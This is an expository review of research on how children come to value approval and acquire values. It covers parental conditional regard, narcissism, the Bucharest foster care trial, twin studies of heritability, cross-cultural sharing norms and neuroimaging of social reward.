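A simple reward model does not easily explain this result. A child who tidies grudgingly still gets the toys into the box and presumably still pleases her mother, so both kinds of compliance should strengthen tidying. A child who tidied willingly was hardly more likely than others to leave the forbidden toys alone willingly, and willingness at each task predicted only the matching behaviour when the child was alone. This counts against the explanation that willing children care more about pleasing their mothers, since a general wish to please should have affected both tasks. Temperament also mattered, since fearful children and those who could hold back an impulse complied more willingly, mostly with the ban.

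The order of events here is only limited evidence that one behavior produces the other. With the forbidden toys, committed compliance correlates with later rule-keeping when alone at a little over 0.2 on average, and rule-keeping when alone correlates with later committed compliance at almost exactly 0.2. Both may therefore express the same growing ability or attitude.

Kochanska and Aksan, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, likewise found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted rule-keeping at preschool age, but situational compliance did not. Shared pleasure between mother and toddler also predicted some measures of rule-keeping. Kochanska, in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, suggested that children who comply willingly come to see themselves as good and act accordingly. This resembles Adam Smith's desire to deserve approval.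 Her test of the idea with 74 children aged 56 months supported it only for boys. With so few children, the difference between boys and girls could easily be due to chance.

### Affection with conditions

Some parents show extra affection when a child meets their expectations, or become cold when the child falls short. Psychologists call this conditional regard. Ryan and Deci expect it to produce introjection, which means obeying because of internal pressure. Sociometer theory implies that it could also make children usefully alert to what others expect.

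Assor, Roth and Deci (2004), in *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, asked 110 university students whether their parents' affection had depended on how well they controlled their emotions, helped others, studied or played sport. Students who remembered more conditional affection reported more internal pressure to do these things, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.53. They also did them slightly more often, except that students who remembered affection depending on their schoolwork studied no more than anyone else. If affection is a powerful reward, it should have affected behaviour more than this.

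Anyone who felt pressured or unhappy when answering might have remembered their parents as colder than they were. In a separate study, Assor and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking 124 mothers about their own parents and asking each mother's daughter about the mother. Mothers who remembered conditional affection from their parents tended to have daughters who reported it from their mothers. The correlation was 0.21 for grandmothers' conditional affection and 0.36 for grandfathers'. But shared genes could contribute to these correlations, and neither study followed anyone over time.

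*Parental conditional regard* (Haines and Schutte, 2022) combined 31 samples totaling 11,404 participants, mostly adolescents and young adults. The table gives average correlations with conditional regard, including separate figures for extra affection after success and less affection after failure.

| Outcome | Overall | Giving extra affection | Withdrawing affection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introjection | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
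| Self-worth that depends on meeting standards | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Closeness to parents, friends or partners | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.27 |

These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.33 means that differences in conditional regard account for about 11 per cent of the differences in introjection. The overall figure for introjection comes from only five samples, and the one for depressive symptoms from four.

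A reward model can explain why only withdrawing affection, and not giving extra, is clearly linked to depression, provided that a child's mood depends on the total amount of affection. Suppose a child normally gets 5 units of affection. One parent gives 7 after a success and 5 after a failure, while another gives 5 and 3. Success brings 2 units more than failure in both families, so a learner who compares the two outcomes has the same reason to succeed. But if the child succeeds half the time, the first parent gives 6 on average and the second gives 4. Roth, Assor and colleagues (2009) also distinguished between giving extra affection and withdrawing it in their work with Israeli ninth-graders, *The emotional and academic consequences of parental conditional regard*. Haines and Schutte report that the adolescents' resentment of their parents was more closely linked to withdrawn affection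 than to extra affection.

Extra affection may still be harmful, because it was linked to unstable self-worth as closely as withdrawal was. Psychologists call self-worth contingent when it rises and falls with a person's success at meeting certain standards. A pupil with contingent self-worth may feel like a good person after a high mark and worthless after a low one. If everyone's self-esteem responds to acceptance to some degree, as sociometer theory holds, upbringing may affect how strongly it responds, and to what.

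The students in Assor and colleagues' study who remembered conditional affection also tended to say that their satisfaction after a success soon faded. The prediction-error rule may explain this, if people's feelings follow the error. Someone who has learned to expect 0.9 units of approval gains only 0.1 from a success that brings 1, but loses 0.9 from a failure that brings none, so success would feel mostly like relief. *Planting the seed* found that university students whose parents had withdrawn appreciation over schoolwork were more likely to have self-esteem that depended on grades. They also tended to study excessively, which was linked to exhaustion.

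### Warmth and overvaluation

Parents can also approve of a child too much, believing the child is more special and deserving than others. Some social learning theorists think children adopt this view of themselves and become narcissistic, meaning they feel superior and entitled to privileges. Psychoanalytic theorists have instead attributed narcissism to a lack of parental warmth, which leaves the child looking elsewhere for admiration.

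*Origins of narcissism in children* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2015) compared these explanations in 565 Dutch children and their parents. The children were 7 to 11 when the study began, and the families completed questionnaires four times, six months apart. Overvaluation predicted later narcissism but not self-esteem, while warmth predicted self-esteem and a lack of it did not predict narcissism.

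The researchers used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each score from earlier scores. In its simplest form, it is:

N(t+1) = a × N(t) + b × O(t)

N is the child's narcissism and O is the parents' overvaluation. The model controls for the child's earlier narcissism, so b measures whether overvaluation predicts a change in narcissism. A matching equation tests whether narcissistic children lead their parents to overvalue them.

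Effects of this kind are usually small, because most children score much as they did six months before, but they can add up. Suppose a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, and one child's parents stay one standard deviation above average in overvaluation. That child would score 0.1 standard deviations higher than a similar child after six months, 0.22 higher after the 18 months of the study, and eventually about 0.33 higher. This calculation uses illustrative values and is valid only if the relationship is causal.

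The results are a problem for any theory that treats approval as a single quantity, since warmth and overvaluation both give a child plenty of it. They fit the theory that children treat praise as a message. "I'm glad you're here" and "you are better than the others" may be equally pleasant to hear, but a child who believes them will draw different conclusions from each. Overvaluing parents also tend to make their regard conditional on the child living up to their inflated standards, according to *Early physiological indicators of narcissism and self-esteem in children*.

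Harsh parenting may contribute to a different part of narcissism. In a study of 674 Mexican-origin families, Wetzel and Robins found that children were more willing to exploit others at 14 if their parents had been hostile to them at 12, and less willing if their parents had kept track of what they were doing. The pattern held whether the researchers relied on reports from the children, the parents' spouses or observers. Neither hostility, warmth nor monitoring predicted feelings of superiority. This is consistent with the Dutch results, because Wetzel and Robins did not measure overvaluation.

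### Foster care by lot

Researchers can't normally decide at random who brings up a child. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. It began in 2001 with 136 children, aged about two on average, living in six institutions in Bucharest. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families they had trained and which would stay in institutional care. The researchers also followed 72 children of similar age who had always lived with their own families.

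The institutions had about twelve children to each caregiver, so a child could expect little individual attention or approval. At 42 months, Anna Smyke and colleagues watched how the children behaved when a caregiver left the room and came back. About half of those assigned to foster care were securely attached, compared with fewer than one in five of those assigned to stay in an institution and about two thirds of those who had never lived in one. Since the two assigned groups differed only by chance at the start, foster care must have caused most of the difference between them.

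*Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* found that, at about age 12, the children assigned to foster care were better at several kinds of associative learning, including learning from reward. Poorer learning partly accounted for the link between early deprivation and later depression and trouble with peers. Parents and other carers may therefore affect how readily a child learns from any reward, including approval, in addition to supplying the rewards from which children learn their values.

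The effects may be larger than these comparisons suggest. The researchers did not prevent children in the institutional group from moving to families, and many had moved by age 12. If half of that group had moved and gained as much as the foster children, the measured difference between the groups would be only half the true effect.

The project comes closer than any laboratory study to comparing toddlers who have received very different amounts of approval. But foster families also gave children more conversation, comfort and stability, so the results can't isolate the effect of approval. The comparisons also didn't measure how much the children cared about being judged. Some children from institutions are unusually friendly towards strangers, which is surprising if interest in people depends on a history of rewards from them, but children can be friendly to strangers without caring what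 those strangers think.

### Values from youth to old age

Even if upbringing affects a child's values, the effect may not last. Values can be stable in two ways. The average person may care about tradition as much at 60 as at 20, or people who care about it more than their peers at 20 may still do so at 60. If everyone's concern for tradition grew by the same amount, values would be stable only in the second way.

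*Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) investigated the first sense with data from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. In an online quiz that matched them to a Star Wars character, participants rated how much they resembled the people in 20 short descriptions. Older participants put more weight on tradition, conformity and security, and less on enjoyment and achievement.

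The differences were fairly small. A model that used all 20 answers could pick the older of two random participants about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It reached 70 per cent only when the two were more than 20 years apart in age. Broad categories also hid opposite trends. Among the descriptions of conformity, for example, older people identified more with the one about respect but less with the one about behaving properly.

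Being young was most strongly associated with the description of someone who thinks success is very important and likes to impress other people. The wish for approval may weaken with age, perhaps because older people have less to gain from impressing anyone, or because secure relationships already meet their need to belong. But the description combines success with admiration, so older people may instead care less about success.

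Gvirtz and colleagues compared people of different ages at roughly the same time, so they could not separate the effects of ageing from those of being born in a different decade. A 70-year-old who values tradition may have valued it just as much at 20. The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of 27.5. The study does not show whether individuals keep the values they had as children, although Gvirtz and colleagues note that most reviews emphasise stability. They also cite research that links changes in values to migration, parenthood and war. Early values therefore seem durable but not fixed, though the evidence is much better for adults than for the years between early childhood and 18.

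### Children's influence and shared genes

Except in the Bucharest trial, the link between upbringing and later motives could arise because children affect how their parents treat them. A child who tidies willingly gives her mother little reason to use force, and a withdrawn teenager may make his parents less affectionate. Haines and Schutte cite evidence that parents and children influence each other, which could turn a small initial difference into a large one. They also cite Assor and colleagues (2020), who found that mothers' attitudes to conditional regard, measured during pregnancy, predicted how helplessly their children later responded to failure. Because the mothers held these attitudes before the birth, their children could not have caused them.

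Shared genes could still explain part of that result. Suppose a genetic tendency to worry about approval correlates at 0.6 with both conditional regard in parents and contingent self-worth in children, and that parents' and children's levels of the tendency correlate at 0.5. Even if parents' behaviour had no effect, conditional regard and contingent self-worth would correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is more than half of the 0.29 that Haines and Schutte found. The assumed genetic influence is strong, so the true contribution of genes may be smaller, but nobody can assume it is zero.

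The research on narcissism has the same weakness. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye*, a study of 519 Italian children, linked fathers' narcissistic traits to their children's through overvaluation. A father who thinks highly of himself may teach his child to do the same, or he may overvalue the child and separately pass on genes for narcissism. Brummelman and colleagues took account of children's earlier narcissism, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because genes can also affect how a child changes.

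Researchers in Bucharest chose by lot which children went to foster families, so neither the children's behaviour nor their genes can explain the differences between the groups. But the trial compared families with institutions, and nobody can assign children by lot to warm or demanding parents. To separate upbringing from inheritance in ordinary families, researchers have to compare relatives who share different proportions of their genes.

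## Twins, families and societies: where differences in values come from

Identical twins raised together share a home and practically all their genes. Fraternal twins raised together also share a home, but on average they share only half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins agree more than fraternal twins about how much success or adventure matters, their genes are a likely reason. Researchers have used this comparison to study children's values, and some have included parents to find out how families pass values on. Explaining differences between societies requires other evidence, because twins raised together almost always grow up in the same society.

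### How a twin study works

The simplest calculation divides the differences between people into three shares. A is the share associated with genes, C is the share due to surroundings that make twins alike, and E is everything else. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, so their scores should correlate at A + C. Fraternal twins have half of A and all of C in common, so theirs should correlate at A/2 + C. Rearranging gives:

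A = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

C = 2 × fraternal − identical

E = 1 − identical

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. The children read short descriptions of people and rated how much each person was like them. The table applies the formulas to three values, using the correlations for 138 identical pairs and 132 same-sex fraternal pairs.

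| Value | Identical | Fraternal | A (genes) | C (shared surroundings) | E (everything else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction: making one's own choices | 0.38 | 0.19 | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Stimulation: excitement and risk | 0.26 | 0.21 | 10% | 16% | 74% |
| Achievement: success and impressing people | 0.49 | 0.04 | 90% | −41% | 51% |

The figures for achievement include a negative share, which is impossible. One reason may be chance. With this many twins, the true figure for self-direction, estimated at 38 per cent, could easily be anywhere from zero to about 80 per cent. Another possible reason is that some genes matter only in combination. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share few of them, so doubling the difference exaggerates the effect of genes. Kandler and his colleagues allowed for this in a fuller model that also included the twins' parents,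 and estimated the genetic share for achievement at 47 per cent.

The formulas assume that parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect their values. If that is wrong, A is too high. They also assume that the twins' parents did not choose each other for their similar values. Couples who do so tend to be genetically alike in whatever influences those values, which makes their fraternal twins more alike. The formulas then count some of the genetic effect as an effect of shared surroundings.

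The names of the shares can also mislead. Events at home contribute to C only if they make the twins more alike. If a divorce makes one twin long for security and the other for independence, its effect is part of E. E also includes measurement errors, such as a nine-year-old ticking the wrong box.

### Three studies of children's values

Most of this research uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges values along two dimensions. One runs from concern for other people's welfare to concern for one's own power and success. The other runs from conservation, which means conformity, security and tradition, to openness to change.

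*Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath, 2011) was the first such study of children, with 271 German twin pairs aged 7 to 11. Heritability was 49 per cent for the first dimension and 34 per cent for the second. The twins' shared surroundings accounted for none of the remaining differences.

The same score may have different causes in different children. Knafo and Spinath looked separately at children whose values were unusual for their sex. Among girls who cared unusually little about others compared with their own success, genes accounted for 76 per cent of the gap between them and the average girl. Genes accounted for none of the gap between the average boy and boys who cared unusually much about others. Only a small part of the sample can be at either extreme, so this finding needs to be replicated.

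Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015, *Values in Middle Childhood*) tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. Each twin worked with a separate experimenter and sorted 20 cartoon stickers by importance. Genes accounted for 47 per cent of the differences in concern for power and success, 29 per cent in concern for others and 31 per cent in conservation. They accounted for none of the differences in openness to change, while shared surroundings accounted for 19 per cent. Uzefovsky and her colleagues suggest this is because seven-year-olds have little freedom to act on an inborn taste for novelty. But only 62 of the pairs were identical, so the result for openness could be due to chance.

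The Israeli children from religious families valued conservation more than the others. If the effect of religion is small, this is compatible with the finding that shared surroundings had no effect on conservation, even though twins share their family's religion. A correlation of 0.2 between a family's religion and a child's values would account for only 4 per cent of the differences, which a study of 174 pairs could easily miss. Young children don't choose their family's religion, so Uzefovsky and colleagues take the link as a sign that religion shapes values. The link could also arise because religious parents pass on genes that favour conservation.

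*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review by Twito and Knafo-Noam of all published twin studies of values, reports that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values in most studies. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Small studies reach significance only when their estimates are large, so the true figures may be lower on average. The shared environment generally had less influence than genes, and influences that twins did not share played some part in every value.

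### Parents or peers

Children resemble their parents in values to some degree, and psychologists have often explained this by upbringing. Kandler and his colleagues could test this explanation because 388 mothers and 249 fathers in their German study had rated the same descriptions as their children. Genes accounted for about 39 per cent of the differences in self-direction. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so genes alone should produce a correlation of about 0.2 between parent and child. The observed correlations were between 0.13 and 0.23, so teaching can explain little of the resemblance.

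On average across eight values, genes accounted for 26 per cent of the differences between children, and the direct influence of parents' values accounted for 1 per cent. Other parts of the environment that twins shared accounted for 7 per cent, and everything else for 65 per cent. After correcting for measurement error, genes accounted for 37 per cent and influences that twins didn't share for 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that the same genes affect values at age 9 and at age 40. If they don't, genes explain less of the similarity between parents and children, and upbringing could explain more.

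The American psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued in the 1990s that parents have little lasting effect on their children's personalities. She thought that children learn how to behave outside the home from other children, and that they don't apply lessons from home elsewhere. One of her examples was the children of immigrants, who usually end up with their friends' accent rather than their parents'.

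The German results fit her doubts about parents better than her claim about peers. Twins often have the same classmates, so if classmates shaped values strongly, the surroundings that twins share outside their parents' influence should matter a great deal. Yet those surroundings accounted for only 7 per cent. Kandler and his colleagues point out that twins can also have different friends, whose effects would belong to the unshared part. But they did not measure friendships, and illness, a memorable teacher or luck could be just as important. An accent is also a poor guide to values, because a child can sound like a classmate without caring about the same things.

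Parents may also have effects that this method cannot detect. The model measures whether children copy their parents' values, so it would miss the influence of a strict father whose son became a rebel. Siblings may also understand the same lesson differently, which is the step that Grusec and Goodnow emphasised. A twin study also cannot detect a lesson that all parents teach equally well. Such a lesson may partly explain why the German parents and children both rated caring for others near the top and power at the bottom.

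### Attitudes that parents do pass on

Religion and politics are partial exceptions to the family's weak effect on values. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study that followed twins from adolescence to young adulthood. Shared surroundings accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in religious values at first and 37 per cent later, while heritability rose from 29 to 41 per cent.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) examines these two political attitudes in 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, obedience and established customs. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. Both were partly heritable. Parents also passed on authoritarianism in ways that genes could not explain, but beyond their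 genes they had a negligible influence on social dominance orientation.

The study does not explain the contrast. Parents may find it easier to teach obedience and custom because a family can practise both every day at dinner, while a child has fewer chances to see how a parent ranks social groups. The measures were also crude, with four questions for each attitude. Answers to the social dominance questions were only loosely related to one another, which makes a modest parental influence harder to detect.

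Authoritarian parents also tended to provide genes and a home that favoured authoritarianism. Behaviour geneticists call this a passive gene–environment correlation, because the child does nothing to cause it. In an active correlation, people choose surroundings that suit their inherited tendencies, as when a cautious teenager makes cautious friends. In an evocative one, they provoke reactions that strengthen those tendencies, as when a curious girl's questions lead her teacher to lend her books. An ordinary twin study counts much of the effect of such friends and books as genetic, because identical twins tend to choose and provoke the same things.

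### Does heritability refute shard theory?

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used evidence of this kind to argue against shard theory, the theory that values grow out of a few innate rewards through learning. He called it a relatively "blank slate" theory. He argued that if everyone started with the same simple rewards, differences in values should come from family and culture. Yet political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, and growing up in the same family often makes little difference to them. Miller added that heritability tends to rise with age, whereas it should fall if genes set up the brain before birth and experience shapes it afterwards. He also cited evidence that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, which is largely shaped by learning according to shard theory.

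Pope and Turner were surprised to be counted as defenders of the blank slate. They replied that their theory concerns how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic control. They guessed that genes account for about half of the differences in a typical trait, including values. They also thought that innate rewards vary between individuals. For example, breeders have produced tame foxes by selection, which was possible only because foxes already differed in inherited ways.

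Turner also gave the example of mathematical skill, which seems to be heritable even though human ancestors did no algebra. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have built a circuit for it, and genes may instead affect how well the relevant parts of the brain learn. A reader added that playing basketball is probably heritable too, but indirectly, through height.

The same reasoning can explain why heritability might rise with age. Byrnes imagined a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She shows no sign of this as a child because she has never encountered such ideas. As an adult she comes across them, likes them and seeks out more. Her genes now affect her views more because she has had more experience. But heritability doesn't always rise. Kandler, Instinske and Bell expected genes to matter more for political attitudes at 27 than at 15, but found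 no significant change.

Miller's evidence therefore rules out a version of shard theory in which everyone has identical innate rewards and learns in the same way, but Pope and Turner don't hold that version. Because their version is compatible with almost any heritability, though, twin studies can't support it either. To test it, researchers would have to measure the steps between genes and values. If the theory is right, genes linked to a value should affect it mostly through what people find rewarding and what then happens to them. Identical twins with very different experiences should also differ more in specific values than in how strongly they react to rewards in general.

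### Learning to share in different societies

Twin studies compare people who live in much the same culture. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) compares eight societies, ranging from Berlin and Phoenix to the Hadza foragers of Tanzania. In the study, 255 adults and 833 children could each keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an anonymous person of about their own age. They first watched a video in which a local adult said that both choices were fine.

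About 54 per cent of the American adults shared, compared with 20 per cent of the Hadza and 20 per cent of the Shuar in Ecuador. Adults in every society except the Hadza, with whom the researchers used a shorter procedure, also said whether it was more correct to say that sharing was right or that keeping both rewards was right. People shared more if they thought sharing was right. Whatever their own opinion, they also shared more if others in their society thought it was right.

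Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight and did so reliably from about ten. In six of the societies, other children watched a video in which an adult called sharing either right or wrong. Hearing that sharing was right multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, while hearing that it was wrong multiplied them by about 0.36. If 30 per cent of a group would otherwise share, about 65 per cent would share after hearing it was right and about 13 per cent after hearing it was wrong. The effect developed in broadly the same way in all six societies.

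House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop the same readiness to respond to norms, and that this readiness leads to different behaviour where the norms differ. Children could develop it by learning that adults reward compliance, so it need not be the kind of inborn system that Sripada and Stich proposed. The effect of one video also doesn't show that the children had acquired a value. House and colleagues suggest that in Berlin and Phoenix, where even four-year-olds followed the video, the youngest may simply have been doing what an adult wanted.

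Children can learn such norms in different ways, even when their peoples live side by side, as the BaYaka and Bandongo do in the Republic of the Congo. The BaYaka, who are foragers, must share any food they have, and others may demand a portion. The Bandongo, who fish and farm, treat food as family property and owe shares to particular relatives. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) found that children learned how to share within their own group and with the other group in middle childhood, although the researchers had expected sharing within the group to come first. Adults said they had learned from parents and other children, but Bandongo adults mostly remembered being told what to do, while BaYaka adults mostly remembered watching and imitating.

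BaYaka adults rarely punish a particular person for failing to share. Instead, they blame poor hunting on improper sharing, denounce selfishness in public speeches, or mock it by acting it out. A BaYaka child can therefore learn to value sharing without anyone rewarding or scolding them, which fits Rigoli's proposal that people adopt goals they see others pursue. But the adults were recalling their childhoods, and people may remember an example better than frequent small signs of approval. Children can also see that generous people are welcome at other families' fires.

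### Where adults seldom praise

If children learn to want approval because it comes with food and comfort, those who are rarely praised should care less about it. The Gusii of south-western Kenya are one of the best-known examples of a people who praise children rarely. LeVine (1989), in *Preschool Experience*, describes mothers whose first aim was to keep their babies alive. They kept the babies calm, discouraged them from expecting attention, and talked to them far less than middle-class American carers did. LeVine and his colleagues later reported that Gusii mothers also avoided praising older children, because they thought praise would make them conceited and disobedient.

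Gusii mothers held and soothed their babies more than American mothers did, and responded quickly when they cried. *Cultural and Educational Variations in Maternal Responsiveness* (Richman, Miller and LeVine, 1992) compared Gusii mothers with mothers in suburban Boston to test whether local conventions of conversation affect how mothers respond to babies. A mother who thinks it pointless to chat to a baby may show affection by picking the baby up.

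These families come close to a natural test of the claim that approval is an acquired reward, because the babies received food and comfort with few cheerful words. But LeVine did not measure how much the children cared about being judged. Even if they cared as much as American children, the theory could still be true, since a child can learn to read a relaxed face or the absence of a scolding as approval. If they seemed to care less, they might have learned to hide it. The Gusii show that parents can raise obedient, hard-working children without much praise, so children don't need much praise to acquire such values.

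### Heritable within a society, learned between societies

High heritability within each society doesn't imply that genes also explain the differences between societies, even though societies differ in ancestry as well as in customs. Suppose, for example, that children learn to value sharing from praise, and that how strongly they value it equals their sensitivity to praise multiplied by how often adults praise sharing. Sensitivity depends entirely on genes, and in each of two towns, equal numbers of children have a sensitivity of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Adults praise sharing every time in Northtown and 40 per cent of the time in Southtown.

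| Child's sensitivity to praise | Value of sharing in Northtown | Value of sharing in Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Within each town, heritability is 100 per cent, because all the children receive the same amount of praise and only their genes differ. Yet every child had to learn the value, and the gap between the two towns' averages comes entirely from praise. A twin study that sampled both towns equally would put heritability at about 15 per cent and shared surroundings at about 85 per cent. If adults in both towns stopped praising sharing, nobody would learn to value it and the differences would disappear.

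Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that a trait's heritability reflects the culture in which it is measured as much as the trait itself. In Australia, for instance, pale skin increases the risk of skin cancer, but sunscreen and hats reduce it. The more consistently people use them, the less the genes for pale skin should affect who gets cancer. Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that behaviour geneticists overestimate the influence of genes, because most studies sample a narrow range of wealthy societies. An estimate from Germany may be right for Germany but misleading when applied to people in general.

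The two imaginary towns show only that learning could explain a gap between societies. Some of the real evidence comes from places where ancestry is unlikely to matter much. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran a sharing game in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne, one affluent and one deprived. On average, players in the affluent neighbourhood gave away close to half of their money, and players in the deprived one gave close to a tenth. Genes are an implausible explanation for so large a gap within one city. Different values might explain it, but so might poverty itself, because people who are short of money have a good reason to keep it.

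### People who move

Migrants could provide a better test, because they keep their genes and early upbringing but change their surroundings. Gvirtz and colleagues cite research that links migration to changes in people's values, but such a link can be hard to interpret. If immigrants who arrived long ago have values closer to the local ones than recent arrivals do, they may have learned new values, since their genes haven't changed. But immigrants who feel out of place may also be more likely to go home, leaving those who fitted in from the start.

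Researchers could avoid this problem by questioning the same people before and after they migrate. Even then, a change soon after the move might be a reaction to the upheaval rather than something they learned from their new neighbours. The values of immigrants' children would be even harder to interpret, because children who held the values of the old country could have got them from their upbringing, their genes or life in an immigrant community.

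Behaviour, at least, can change quickly. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* reports that children change how generously they act after only brief contact with a new group. It also cites research on the Hadza, who often move between camps. Some camps remained more cooperative than others even as their members changed, which suggests that newcomers adapt to the people around them. Quick adjustment is weak evidence of a new value, though, because a newcomer who shares because everyone else does may go back to the old habit after leaving.

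Rigoli and Lennon suggest why values might change more slowly than circumstances. When a society changes, new rewards and punishments may push people towards new values, while their habit of adopting other people's goals holds them to the old ones. Rigoli and Lennon were writing about historical change, but migrants face a similar conflict. A boy who moves abroad with his family may find that his teachers reward independence, while at home he sees his parents defer to his grandfather.

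Brothers and sisters who migrated together at different ages could help to separate these influences. They have the same parents, but the youngest spends more of childhood in the new country. If the youngest grew up with values closer to the local ones, and younger siblings in families that stayed behind showed no such difference, genes could not explain the difference. Researchers could then find out how much other children in the neighbourhood influence values by comparing families that settled among others from their old country with families that did not.

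## Does approval act as a reward? Brain imaging and social media data

Brain imaging and social media data record how people respond to approval, which studies comparing the values of twins or migrants don't. Scanners can measure a person's brain response within seconds of a compliment, and social media platforms keep a dated record of every post and how many people liked it. Researchers have used both kinds of data to test whether approval works like money or food in models of reinforcement learning. If it does, unexpected approval should produce a prediction error, and people should do more of whatever wins approval.

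### Praise and money in the brain

*Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2008) reports brain scans of 19 people during two tasks. In one task, participants won money by choosing cards. In the other, they read descriptions of their character that they believed strangers had given. Flattering descriptions increased activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward, and the active areas overlapped with those for money. The Japanese research institute NIPS (2008) concluded that the striatum processes social rewards much as it processes money.

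The scans measured changes in blood oxygen, and each point in a scan covers a very large number of neurons. Praise and money could therefore activate different cells that lie close together. In *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, Wake and Izuma (2017) looked at finer patterns of activity and found that praise and money produced similar patterns in parts of the striatum. This makes it more likely that the same cells respond to both. But they reanalysed the 2008 scans, so their result depends on the same 19 people.

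Other studies have found differences between social rewards and money. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* reported that people used Facebook more if their nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, responded more strongly to praise of themselves than to praise of someone else. Its response to money did not predict their Facebook use. In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, a 2025 study, the upper part of the striatum was active while people waited for either money or a social reward. When the reward arrived, most of the activity was towards the back of the brain, and it differed between the two. The overlap may therefore be more reliable when people expect a reward than when they receive one, although Izuma and his colleagues had found it when people received the reward.

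### Better or worse than expected

A region that becomes active after every compliment might respond simply because compliments are interesting. Prediction errors provide a more specific test, because the same compliment should produce a larger response when it is a surprise. In 2011 Rebecca Jones and colleagues used three peers who gave adults positive feedback at different rates. If positive feedback is worth 1 and a participant has learned each peer's rate, the prediction errors should be:

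| How often the peer approves | Error after approval | Error after no approval |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| 66% | +0.34 | −0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | Never happens |

Participants came to respond faster to the faces of peers who approved more often, and rated them as more likeable. Activity in the lower part of the striatum and in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, correlated with the expectations a reinforcement learning model calculated for each trial. This is good evidence that adults learn whom to expect approval from in much the way they learn which option pays money, but it doesn't show how approval became rewarding to them.

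*Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity* (Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues, 2009) applied prediction error to disagreement with a group. Participants rated how attractive women's faces were, then saw what they were told was a group's average rating. When they rated the faces again, their ratings moved towards the group's. According to the review *The neuroscience of social conformity*, disagreement with the group reduced activity in the nucleus accumbens and increased it in a region involved in detecting conflict. Larger changes in activity predicted more conformity afterwards.

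Klucharev and colleagues compared this response to a prediction error. Suppose agreeing with the group is worth 1 and a participant expects to agree 70 per cent of the time. Disagreement then produces an error of −0.7, and changing the rating makes another error less likely. But a participant might also treat the group's opinion as information about the face. Misjudging a face is also an error, and the participant can correct it without caring what anyone thinks of them.

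*Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) tested the reward explanation in two studies with 359 people. Three strangers played online at the same time, each choosing between two abstract shapes. They then saw what the other two had chosen and what both shapes had paid, so they didn't need the others' choices to work out which shape had paid more. After each round, both shapes changed to a colour that depended on whether the player had won and how many others had made the same choice.

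If agreement is a reward, colours that accompany it should become more attractive, as a neutral stimulus does when it accompanies food. In the first study, players came to like colours more when they accompanied winning money, but not when they accompanied agreement. Players were still more likely to stay with a losing shape if the other two players had also chosen it than if the other two had chosen differently. A model in which people copy others explained their choices better than one in which agreement is a reward.

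Money had only a small effect on how much people liked the colours, so the study could have missed an even smaller effect of agreement. Agreeing with strangers about a shape is also very different from being praised by them. Mauter and Liljeholm's results therefore weaken the case that people conform because agreement is rewarding, but they don't show whether praise is rewarding.

### Why the overlap cannot show that approval is innate

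Even if approval activates the striatum, as food and money do, that doesn't show that people are born wanting approval, because people have to learn to value money. *Being right, but losing money*, a study of joint decisions, describes money as "rewarding due to learned associations". The striatum's response to praise could also depend on learning.

Comparing the brain's response to praise with its response to food would not show whether people are born wanting approval or learn to want it. *Reward Network Activations of Win Versus Loss in a Monetary Gambling Task* notes that innate and acquired rewards may produce similar responses in the brain. It also lists appreciation, like money, as an acquired reward, but the similarity it describes could not establish that. Someone who holds either theory would expect an adult's striatum to respond to praise. If both theories make that result equally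 likely, seeing it should not change anyone's confidence in either.

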